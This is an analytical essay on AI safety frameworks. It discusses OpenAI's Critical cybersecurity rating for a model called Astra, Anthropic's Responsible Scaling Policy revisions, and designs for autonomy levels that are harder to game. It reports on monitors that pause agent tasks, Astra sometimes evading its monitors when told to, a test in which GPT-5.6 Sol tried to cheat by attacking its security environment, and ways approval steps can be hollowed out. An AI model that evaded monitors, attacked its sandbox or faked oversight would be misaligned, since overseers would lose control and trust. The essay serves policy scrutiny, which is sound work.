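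Whether this satisfied the framework depends on when the rule began to apply. OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model "until we have specified safeguards and security controls" that meet a Critical standard. In August, it could argue that it had not yet rated Astra Critical. When it confirmed the rating, it also announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release, so it never had to halt development completely. The delay in confirming the rating does not show that OpenAI was avoiding the rule, since it was still testing the model and had already imposed many restrictions.

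A more serious weakness is that nobody outside OpenAI could compare the safeguards with a Critical standard set in advance, because the security controls listed in the 2025 framework are for High models. OpenAI described the measures it took for Astra, and its leadership found them sufficient on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. In less than four weeks, the company worked out what Critical required and decided that its first Critical model met those requirements. It had expected to update the framework first, but had not published an update.

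### What the rating changed in practice

Some of the new controls were a response to the Hugging Face attack, so the effect of the rating is hard to isolate. The clearest effects were inside OpenAI, which encrypted saved copies of Astra, restricted who could use them, and required alignment tests before staff could use the model. OpenAI had already required monitoring of training and tests that involved tools, and from August 7 it monitored every use of Astra with tools.

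Under this system, automated detectors pass suspicious activity to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

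OpenAI also extended monitoring to customers who use Astra with tools. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task. OpenAI warned that the monitor might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, and that it might miss harmful behaviour or act too late.

The rating made less difference to the hacking help an ordinary customer could get. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that the standard release refuses advanced tasks such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw can be used in an attack. OpenAI first limited these abilities to a group of testers and planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for authorised security work. The system card gives the share of tasks each version completed.

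| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | Astra, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 2.4% | 90% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks for security testing | 8% | 7.4% | 66% | 76.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, already refused nearly all of this work in its standard version. Astra's stricter treatment shows more clearly in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, where Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent.

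### Whether the 2023 rule would have allowed the release

The 2023 rule would probably have allowed the standard version, but only with a second score of Medium or lower, and OpenAI published no such score for Astra. Under the old definitions, a Medium model could more than halve the time that skilled attackers needed for important tasks. A High model could develop proofs of concept for valuable exploits against well-protected targets without human help. Medium is plausible, since the standard version of Astra completed only 2.4 percent of exploit-writing tasks. But the 2023 tests were supposed to find the worst known case, and in the jailbreak tests 8.5 percent of requests got past the model's own refusals, although OpenAI has other filters behind them.

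With Daybreak Blue, Astra would almost certainly have scored at least High if OpenAI had repeated the capability tests. But OpenAI had noted in 2023 that restricting deployment to trusted parties could be an effective safeguard. If that counted towards the second score, the old rule could have allowed the testers' version too.

Astra might not have met the first of the two definitions of Critical in the 2023 text. That definition required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", while the 2025 wording requires only "many hardened real-world critical systems". In one OpenAI test based on the kinds of software used in its internal systems, Astra broke into 10 of 22 targets, which is far from all software. The second definition, which covers new kinds of attack carried out given only a general goal, stayed the same and might still have applied.

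If Astra had counted as Critical, the 2023 rule would have been harder to satisfy during development. OpenAI had promised to have sufficient safeguards in place *by the time* a model reached that level. In one of its example scenarios, a model was forecast to become Critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI would stop training it until safeguards were ready and, if it could find suitable auditors, until an outside audit had confirmed that they worked. In 2026, OpenAI learned from tests run over the previous few days that Astra might have Critical ability, and it was still moving work to more secure systems eleven days after the announcement.

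The old framework also required "dependable evidence" that such a model would not start attacks of Critical severity unless someone explicitly told it to. OpenAI had some encouraging evidence from very hard hacking tasks in which it had planted opportunities to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to, and it later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. A strict reader could reasonably have called this evidence promising but not yet dependable.

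### The ASL-3 security standard in May 2025

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before activating ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on May 14, excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats the standard covers. These are employees who have, or can obtain, access to the systems that process a model's weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run it.

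The standard kept its name but no longer required Anthropic to stop theft by certain employees. People at the company had disagreed about whether the earlier text covered them. If it did, Anthropic probably could not have met the standard in the time available. The change can therefore be described as settling an ambiguity, but Anthropic chose the interpretation that was easier to meet, just before the answer began to matter. The other ASL-3 protections were still substantial. A company in this position could have kept the standard and published an exception for insiders, which would have made the gap easier to see.

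### Anthropic's dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection, but removed this language in version 3.0, in February 2026. GovAI's commentators call the old commitment implied and note that people disagree about how strong it was.

The rewrite also changed the starting point for future safeguards. The old policy started with demanding requirements, which Anthropic could lower if its rivals did not adopt similar ones. Version 3.0 starts with less demanding commitments, and Anthropic adds stronger safeguards if its rivals do too or if it has a clear lead.

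The most important safeguard affected is Security Level 4 on RAND's scale, which is meant to prevent state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had treated it as a future requirement for its own models, but now recommends it for the whole industry. The old policy was also supposed to specify safeguards for two levels beyond current models, while the new one covers only the next level. The new policy also drops references to ASL-4 standards, which Anthropic had never clearly defined. Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place.

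The practical effect became clearer in November 2026, when Anthropic declared its threshold for automated AI research met. That threshold had previously required security against state-backed attackers. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's main commitment at the threshold was to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of targets. One goal is to launch "moonshot" research into unprecedented levels of security, which a company can do without making its models any harder to steal. Anthropic promises to grade its own progress in public, but the goals are not binding.

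### Clauses about rivals

Even the old commitment to pause had exceptions. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose reckless development was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, added a much broader exception in a footnote, which applied if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used this exception, it would also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

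OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause with more conditions. It lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the other company and share information to support that claim.

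Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI normally required 9 for a dangerous model. If a rival released a similar model with safeguards of 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because once criminals can use the rival's model, a second poorly protected model may add little danger, even if the total danger is unacceptable. The clause limits a race between companies, but the minimum safeguards it requires depend on what the least careful company does.

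OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create, among other factors. The framework does not require OpenAI to make a separate public announcement when that risk affects the decision. OpenAI did not cite rivals' weaker safeguards when it announced Astra's release, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had influenced the decision.

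### The defence and the objections

Anthropic's main defence is that one company's pause achieves little if its competitors carry on. A company that pauses may also lose influence and the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Anthropic also argues that some of the old requirements may have been impossible for one company to meet. It cites a RAND report that found Security Level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its later levels loosely enough to comply, but it argues that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Instead, it admitted that it could not promise these safeguards alone.

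Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to persuade governments and competitors to act, but its evidence wasn't strong enough to establish that the risk was either low or high. It supported a large laboratory trial on biological risks, but the results were still unclear, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Governments also gave more attention to competitiveness and growth than to safety.

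Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing its staff to build better filters against weapons-related requests and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. These successes support part of the case for change, since ASL-3 was demanding but achievable. They also show that a firm requirement can make a company do difficult work, and Anthropic may now find it harder to get such work done with non-binding goals.

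GovAI's commentators were at first "rather negative" about the rewrite, mainly because it dropped the pause, which they thought made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning because it required a sacrifice, whereas a report that admits a high risk while justifying a release would attract much less attention.

They became more positive after studying the policy in detail. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the footnote about rivals had always made the commitment conditional. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. They concluded that being honest about constraints was better than making a promise the company would not keep.

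They still had several objections:

- Anthropic had let people believe that the commitment was binding and had not corrected them. Some now trust its other commitments less.
- Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. They may copy the weaker commitments without the new reports and roadmap.
- Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress towards them, as well as deciding what its reports disclose.
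- If the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. It could also make more commitments that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

The last objection is the hardest for Anthropic to answer, because it applies even if the company's reasoning is correct. A developer that would lose too much by pausing alone could still promise a fixed number of security staff. The argument about trust is less one-sided. A company that drops an unrealistic promise early gives the public more warning than one that waits until the promise comes due, but it also shows that its other promises may be temporary.

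OpenAI's slowdown six months later is a limited test of the argument about collective action. OpenAI paused some of its work without waiting for competitors to do the same, and accepted what it described as great cost and delays to its research. This shows that a leading developer can slow down alone when it expects to have safeguards it considers adequate within weeks, but Anthropic was concerned about a pause that could last for years.

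## How to draw levels that are harder to game

Many of the tactics above work because a framework grades intentions, relies on a single number or attaches too much burden to one threshold. Five design changes address these weaknesses, though most of the evidence for them comes from the failures of existing frameworks, and very little from trials of the changes.

### Grading by who is responsible

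One option is to grade a system by what its user must do. *Simplified Proposal for Vehicle Automation Modes* (Koopman, 2022) would replace the six levels of driving automation with four modes, each of which specifies who is responsible for safety.

| Mode | What the person does | Who answers for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Driver Assistance | Steers throughout, with some help | The driver, as in an ordinary car |
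| Supervised Automation | Watches the road and handles whatever the system is not designed for | The driver, unless the automation is defective |
| Autonomous Operation | Nothing, and may be asleep or absent | The vehicle automation |
| Vehicle Testing | Supervises an unfinished system after special training | The organisation running the test |

The testing mode closes what Koopman calls the Level 2 loophole, in which a company puts an unfinished self-driving system on the road with a person behind the wheel and claims that it is only Level 2. Under his scheme, a car is a test vehicle if it might do something dangerous that an ordinary licensed driver could not correct. A company that labels such a car Supervised Automation is selling a defective product and takes on liability for it. Koopman also says the results should show that ordinary drivers are at least as safe with the feature as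 they would be in a comparable car without automated steering.

Tesla's City Streets would probably have counted as a test vehicle, because Koopman thinks ordinary drivers cannot safely supervise turns at junctions with current technology. He admits this limit may be controversial. He also excludes Level 3. In Autonomous Operation, a person may choose to take over, but the car must be able to stop safely if nobody does.

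The modes omit detail that engineers need, and a maker could still reduce its responsibility by promising less. Supervised Automation is defective when it fails at something the driver has been told it handles, so a maker might warn that its car "might not detect all traffic lights". Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, objects that drivers can't learn from such a warning what to look for. He argues that a car that stops itself at most red lights is more dangerous than one that never does, because drivers learn to rely on it. Grading by responsibility therefore needs a rule that makers can pass responsibility to the driver only for limits that are clear and easy to recognise.

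*Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018), from the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed an even simpler scheme. It would tell consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". People are driving if the car needs them to stay engaged in any part of the task. A "Level 2+" car would then be in the same category as any other car that needs a driver.

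The proposal came out of an online survey in July 2018. The researchers analysed answers from 292 experienced drivers with an average age of about 62. Of these, 111 saw SAE's names and definitions for the six levels, and the other 181 saw plainer alternatives, such as "Assisted Driving" and "Self-Driving Test Vehicle". For each type of automation, the drivers ticked the tasks they would still have to perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, responding in an emergency, or none of these. They earned a point for each of the five boxes they correctly ticked or left blank.

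The average score was 2.77 out of 5, barely above the 2.5 expected from ticking boxes at random. The plainer wording did significantly better than SAE's for two of the six types, significantly worse for two, and not significantly differently for the other two. The comparison was also biased toward the plainer wording, because the researchers had tried three sets of names and used the best-scoring name for each type.

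Respondents did worst on cars that drive themselves only in certain conditions, where the plainer names scored between 1.35 and 1.62. The correct answer was "none of these", so those who got it wrong thought they had more to do than they did, which is the safer mistake. They understood the two ends of the scale best, and Seppelt and colleagues concluded that two categories might be enough. But the survey did not test the words "driving" and "riding", so it is better evidence for having fewer categories than for using those two words.

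Having only two categories would leave no room for intermediate labels, but it would create one very large notch between the two. A company could also classify a robotaxi prototype as "driving" because someone sits behind the wheel. The scheme would need something like Koopman's testing mode to prevent this.

### Separate scores in place of one number

A profile gives each property its own score, so a developer can't use a strength in one to suggest progress in another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored an early example, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). Government laboratories, military users and contractors developed it in workshops that began in 2003. ALFUS describes an unmanned vehicle or robot by the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its environment and its independence from people.

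Suppose one robot mows a fenced lawn all day without help, while another searches a collapsed building with a person guiding it every few minutes. The mower scores high on independence and low on the other two axes, and the search robot does the opposite. On a single scale, one of them would have to count as more autonomous. The workshop group moved away from talking about levels and renamed its central concept "Contextual Autonomous Capability". But it designed ALFUS to help people specify and evaluate systems, so we can learn little from the framework about how reliable a profile stays when people have a reason to avoid a high score.

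*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) attaches consequences to an AI agent's profile. It scores each agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how much authority the agent has to act, how sensitive its data is and whether people can undo what it does. An agent goes into the top of three tiers if it scores 3 on any dimension or if its user can only observe it. That tier calls for controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring.

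This "critical dimension" rule addresses the objection that people will average a profile into a new single score. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a tool that advises people on decisions averages 1.42, below the 1.5 threshold for the middle tier. It still goes into the top tier because it may handle regulated data, such as medical records.

But the rule still reduces the profile to a single score, the highest one. The average never changes the tier, since a single 2 already puts an agent in the middle tier. An agent with one 3 is in the same tier as an agent with twelve, so a developer that can't remove the last 3 doesn't get a lower tier for removing the others. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues scored, four ended up in the top tier and none in the lowest. They defend this strictness by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one.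 A high-risk property is a good reason to examine an agent closely, but the full profile is a better guide to which protections the agent needs.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend on who assigns them. In one of their own examples, they give agents that make purchases and payments a 1 for authority to act, though their rubric defines 1 as "read-only or advisory" and gives a 3 to agents with full authority to execute transactions. A 3 would move these agents from the middle tier to the top one. This was probably a slip, but a developer could make the same choice on purpose.

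Profiles are also hard to communicate. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) keeps the SAE level and adds the country, other road users, road type, weather, speed and special requirements, which gives codes such as "4 | US | \* | H+ | IF | v3 | none". An engineer can compare two systems with these codes, but most of AgeLab's respondents would probably not understand them. The technology supplier Mobileye has proposed a shorter profile, which *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) summarises. It covers whether the driver's hands must be on the wheel, whether the driver's eyes must be on the road, whether there is a driver at all, and whether the car must be able to stop safely by itself. Buyers could understand most of that without training.

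### Properties that outsiders can check

A profile is only as reliable as the facts behind each score, and design intent is a poor basis because outsiders cannot observe it. Koopman points out that a car could cross the United States without any help from its driver and still be Level 2. A company could have one remote worker watch ten driverless taxis and claim that they are all Level 2.

Koopman would regulate vehicles by their visible features and behavior. A vehicle that a company markets as a robotaxi, with no driver and no controls on board, would fall under the rules for robotaxis whatever level the company claimed. So would any vehicle whose movement someone can control remotely. The junction test in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* takes the same approach, because anyone can see whether a car turns by itself.

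When levels depend on visible features, a developer cannot lower its level by restating its intentions, but those features are only rough signs of danger. Read literally, the rule about remote control could include a family car that its owner can move out of a tight parking space with a phone. A company might also game the rules by fitting its robotaxi with a steering wheel that nobody uses.

Using observable properties prevents false reports, but it doesn't stop developers from redesigning a system to change its level. Carmakers gamed the Japanese fuel-economy standards by making their cars heavier, even though a car's weight is easy to check. Observable properties therefore work best where changing them also makes the system safer. Adding weight made cars more dangerous, whereas taking away an AI agent's permission to delete files reduces both its score and the damage it can do.

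### One coding agent, classified three ways

Consider an agent that writes code for a company's software team. By default, it asks for approval before editing a file or running a command, but users can switch it to run unattended. It works in one private code repository, remembers only the current session, and has no access to the internet or the live product.

On the scale of five user roles, the agent is Level 4 by default, because the user approves its actions, and Level 5 when it runs unattended. A developer that wants a low number can report the default level, or argue for Level 3 by making the agent ask about the user's preferences before it starts, but neither step makes the unattended setting safer.

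ARC's twelve dimensions give a fuller picture. The scores below are illustrative, and another assessor might disagree with some of them.

| Dimension | With approvals | Unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | 3 |
| Linked actions, authority to act, scale of harm, memory, reversibility, data sensitivity | 2 each | 2 each |
| Scope of decisions, systems reached, control of other agents, aggregation of information, routes for data to leave | 1 each | 1 each |
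| Total | 18 | 20 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| Tier | Middle | Top |

Removing the last human check barely changes the average, but the critical dimension rule puts the unattended agent in the top tier. To avoid that tier, the developer could score the agent's autonomy as 2, which covers agents that act while a person can intervene. The agent has a stop button, so someone could intervene, even if the whole team has gone home. The developer would also have to choose Level 4 in ARC's separate question about autonomy, because Level 5 alone puts an agent in the top tier. ARC lists modes that bypass permission checks among the risks of coding assistants, but that seems to affect only the controls it recommends.

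Still, a false entry in a profile is specific enough to check. If the developer claims that people oversee the agent, a customer can look at the records of its overnight runs to see whether anyone was monitoring it.

The maximum permitted autonomy is the highest level any user can switch on. For this agent it is Level 5, whatever the default. SAE International instead bases the level on the feature in use, so that a driver knows what to do at that moment. A company deciding what safeguards an agent needs has to plan for the most autonomous setting its staff can switch on.

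The developer could lower the maximum honestly by removing the unattended setting. It could also keep the approval step in name only:

- one click approves everything for the rest of the session
- a request approves itself if nobody answers within ten seconds
- an official add-on clicks "approve" on the user's behalf

The definition should therefore count a step as approval only if the agent waits for a person to act and each approval covers a limited, stated set of actions. Even then, people may approve requests without reading them, just as drivers stop watching a car that rarely makes mistakes. Records would also help reveal this, since someone who approves 200 commands in a minute is not reviewing them.

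A level based on the maximum autonomy an agent allows gives developers no credit for a safe default. An agent that one customer in a thousand runs unattended gets the same level as one that everybody runs unattended. Publishing the default level beside the maximum would give developers some credit.

### Duties that rise gradually

Even a better classification leaves the developer with a reason to game it. In the earlier example of a notch, each point on a capability scale was worth 1 million dollars to the developer, and safeguards costing 8 million began at 70 points. Suppose instead that the developer must spend 400,000 dollars on safeguards for every point between 60 and 80. The total is the same, but each extra point still adds 600,000 dollars to the model's net value, so the developer never gains by holding the model back. This works only if the range is wide enough. If a regulator spread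 the same 8 million over only five points, each point would cost 1.6 million in safeguards but add only 1 million in value, and holding the model back would pay again.

Gradual duties do less to prevent false reports. Understating a score of 73 by just over three points saves the whole 8 million with the notch and about 1.2 million on the slope. But on the slope, the developer can save something by understating any score above 60, and can still avoid the entire cost by understating the score enough.

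A slope is also harder to enforce than a clear line. An inspector can check whether a required audit took place but would struggle to prove that a developer with a score of 73 had done only 4 million dollars' worth of safety work instead of the required 5.2 million. Several small steps are a reasonable compromise. With four well-spaced steps of 2 million dollars each, a developer saves at most 2 million by keeping a model just below one of them, and each step is still a clear line. Some clustering would probably continue, as it did in Japan when the government introduced narrower weight steps in 2009.

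Anthropic's recommendations on misaligned AI increase a developer's duties gradually. When it is merely plausible that a model could sabotage its developer's work, the developer's case for safety can be fairly simple and rely mostly on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the case should also rely on things such as monitoring, restrictions on the model's access and evidence that it has no tendency to deceive. A developer then has less to lose by admitting early that a risk is plausible.

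Some duties can't rise gradually. A company either pauses training or doesn't, and a partial defence against state-backed thieves may give very little protection. A framework that needs duties like these will still have notches, or thresholds where the duties jump.

### Arguments in place of fixed levels

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also replace fixed lists of controls with safety arguments. For known chemical and biological weapons, a developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the model. Anthropic lists measures that the argument will probably require, but the developer has to establish the conclusion.

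This stops a company from gaming a level by installing every control on a list without making its model safe. A company could have all the required filters and still release a model that a simple jailbreak unlocks, but it could not then honestly argue that the filters prevent misuse. A developer also gains less by narrowing a single control, as Anthropic did when it excluded certain insiders from its ASL-3 security standard. For automated AI research, Anthropic recommends an argument that covers malicious employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive.

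Capability thresholds still determine when Anthropic thinks a developer should make each argument, so a developer could avoid making one by concluding that its model is below the threshold. Anthropic reduces this problem by promising that its own Risk Reports will analyse the remaining risk from each main threat, not just state whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The main objection is that arguments leave more to judgement than fixed tests do. Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It still moved away from fixed tests in 2024, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance.

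Publishing an argument lets critics examine it. METR could criticise the staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 case on automated research, whereas a bare statement about the threshold would have hidden the survey's weakness. But outsiders can find such faults only if they have enough access, and a company may still ignore what they find.

Developers could limit their room for judgement by stating beforehand which findings would defeat an argument. For example, a developer might argue that its filters stop people from getting help with weapons, and agree to withdraw the argument if testers can find a reliable way around the filters in a week. The developer would then find it harder to explain away a bad result.

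### Designs that combine well

Responsibility, profiles and observable properties work well together because they serve different readers. The coding agent's users need one plain statement, such as "You must approve every change" or "Nobody is checking this agent's work". The company buying the agent needs the profile for its default and maximum settings, with each score tied to a permission or record that the company's staff can inspect.

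Duties can then rise in small steps as the agent gains permissions. The company might require activity logs from the start, a manager's consent for unattended runs, and a sealed test environment for overnight runs. If the agent will also change the live product unattended, its developer could have to provide a full safety argument, because a list of controls is unlikely to cover everything that might go wrong. That last requirement should apply from a clear line, even though this creates a notch.

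Gradual duties and safety arguments are a weaker combination on their own, because both leave the amount of protection to judgement. A developer could argue first that the risk is small and then that a small risk needs little protection. Fixed minimum safeguards would prevent this if safety arguments could add to them but never reduce them.

Minimum safeguards matter even more for dangerous knowledge, where observable properties help less. A coding agent's settings show its permissions, but not whether the underlying model could help someone make a virus. Developers have to test for that, and the result depends on how hard they try. A sensible approach combines minimum safeguards while the answer is uncertain with a published argument for any model that might need stronger ones.

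## Who assigns the level and who may change it

Even well-defined levels require someone to apply them and, eventually, to change their definitions. AI developers mostly do both for their own systems. Several proposals would have outsiders assign the levels, and a few recent laws put conditions on changing the definitions.

### The UK's test for self-driving vehicles

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the decision to the Secretary of State for Transport instead of the manufacturer. A company applies to the Secretary of State, who may authorise its vehicle as self-driving if it passes a two-part test. First, the maker must intend one of the vehicle's features to let it travel autonomously, meaning that equipment controls it and nobody has to monitor the vehicle or the road in order to intervene immediately. Second, the vehicle must be capable of doing this safely and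 legally. J3016 relies on the first part alone. A taxi that its maker sincerely designed to be Level 4 would still fail the Act's test if it couldn't cope with roadworks.

Authorisation also determines who is responsible for the driving. Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2025), in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, explain that a person in the driver's seat keeps some duties, such as making sure passengers wear seat belts, but while the system is driving, the company behind it is responsible for offences such as speeding. Under an earlier act, from 2018, the insurer pays an injured person promptly and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

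A maker can stay outside the scheme by requiring the driver to supervise, but the Act limits what companies can gain from choosing a low level. Ministers can reserve particular terms for authorised vehicles, and a company commits an offence if it uses a reserved term to sell any other vehicle, or if its marketing is likely to make buyers think an unauthorised car can drive itself. Tesla classified its cars as Level 2 for the regulator while selling "Full Self-Driving" to customers, and these rules are aimed at that combination.

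The scheme has little practical record so far. In June 2025, the Department for Transport said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. It also consulted on which marketing terms to reserve. On that timetable, the rules were still being written in 2026, and nobody yet knows how strictly ministers will apply the test. Soder and colleagues, who admire the Act, concede that there is little empirical evidence that its liability rules work.

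### What the Act could teach about AI agents

Soder and colleagues, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the think tank interface, propose sorting AI agents into five levels based on how general an agent's tasks are, who decides when and how it acts, and what outside tools it can use. Responsibility for harm would shift towards the developer as the user's control shrinks.

They see the levels mainly as a guide for courts and insurers. A judge would then often assign the level, after something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent plans a trip, shows its user the plan and books the wrong non-refundable flight. A court could ask whether the user had a real chance to notice the mistake. If the developer had added a meaningless approval button to shift responsibility onto users, that would be harder to hide in court than on a form.

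The scheme is unclear about Level 3. In their summary, Soder and colleagues begin shifting responsibility to developers at Level 3, but their later rule of thumb leaves it with the user at that level. If the travel agent is Level 3, the two versions assign responsibility differently. For some Level 5 agents, Soder and colleagues would consider strict liability, under which a developer pays damages even if it took reasonable care. At Level 4, strict liability would depend on whether built-in checks reduce the danger enough.

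Soder and colleagues hope that a stricter standard at Level 5 would lead developers to build Level 4 agents with proper control points instead. A regulator should want developers to respond to a threshold this way, provided the controls are real. Soder and colleagues also see a danger that users would deploy very autonomous agents in the belief that someone else will pay for the damage, so they want neither developers nor users to escape responsibility completely.

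Courts can't do everything the Act's authorisation scheme is meant to do, because a judgment comes after the harm and some harms have no obvious claimant. Soder and colleagues point out that no comparable scheme exists for AI agents. They ask whether Level 5 agents should need permission for high-risk uses, but leave the question open.

### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify an agent's autonomy level before release. The developer would give the body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. The body would run its own private tests and, if the results supported the argument, issue a certificate stating the maximum level at which the agent may operate. Other developers and agents could read the certificate. Feng and colleagues suggest that a government agency,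 a non-profit such as METR or a company could act as the certifier.

Each certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer lets a certified agent modify a database, the agent may face new situations in which it should ask for approval, so the developer has to renew the certificate. This renewal requirement stops developers from certifying a restricted agent and adding powerful tools afterwards, but it could be a heavy burden for those that update their products every week. Small changes could go through a faster review.

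The proposed assisted evaluation has a weakness as the basis for a cap, because it only finds the least user involvement an agent needs to succeed. An agent that makes too many mistakes alone may be rated Level 3, but a customer could still run it unattended. The certifier would also have to check that the agent stops and waits for its user. Feng and colleagues do not settle who would pay the certifier, which matters a good deal, judging by the record of auditors in other fields.

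### Reading an agent's code

An outsider can learn something about an agent without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, inspected the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for assembling agents from language models. They chose five popular applications and five others they considered significant.

Three researchers graded each application as low, middle or high in autonomy on five attributes. Two concern impact: what actions the system can take and how closed off its environment is. Three concern oversight: how the agents' exchanges are organised, whether a person is involved and how well people can see what is happening. Much of the grading depended on particular settings. For example, an application is high on actions if it can run any code it writes, and high on environment if it runs that code directly on the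 user's machine instead of in a sealed-off container.

| Attribute | Low | Middle | High | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Organisation of exchanges | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Visibility | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

The counts use the researchers' final agreed grades. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Overall kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial. But the raters agreed least about actions, the attribute that best indicates what an agent could damage. The AutoGen settings don't show everything an application can do, because developers can add their own tools or bring in other frameworks.

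An inspector who checks only one setting can also overestimate how closely an agent is supervised. AutoGen has a setting that makes an agent ask for human input after every step, but the agent may carry on after a delay if the developer has also given it an automatic reply. In other applications, a person talks to one agent while several others work unsupervised in the background.

Cihon and colleagues present the study as a pilot. The method needs access to the code, which developers of commercial agents may refuse, and it can't reveal behaviour that appears only when an agent runs. It would probably work best as a first check, since it is quick, avoids the risk of running a dangerous agent and gives a result that others can repeat. One member of the team helped to create AutoGen, which is an advantage in a pilot, but an official inspector would need to be more independent.

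### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic still classifies its own models, but its policy provides for outsiders to examine the reasoning. The current version requires an external review in two cases. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, which may be public or private and may cover only part of a Risk Report. The second, which requires a full review, is when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. Any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that the public version omits that much. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if they think the public version hides too much.

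The rules for a full review are fairly strict:

- Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the trust must approve them.
- Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in the company.
- The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board, with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.
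- They may criticise the company freely as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

The review need not be finished before the board sees the report, although Anthropic says it will work towards that order.

The condition about highly capable models is already hard to interpret. In November 2026, Anthropic declared its research threshold met because of expected progress, not because of any current model. The rule for full reviews refers to a model that crosses the threshold, so it could be read narrowly to mean that no model has triggered it. That reading seems strained because, under the policy, the threshold also reflects the definition of highly capable models. In any case, Anthropic plans to include outside review of its reports for this threshold.

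The reviews published so far have been voluntary. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted when the August report appeared that the trust had not used its new power to demand a review. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, on terms that gave Anthropic considerable control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section on misaligned AI in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They write that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

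METR had deeper access when it reviewed automated research, though Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions existed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see that evidence is missing, but they can't judge it themselves.

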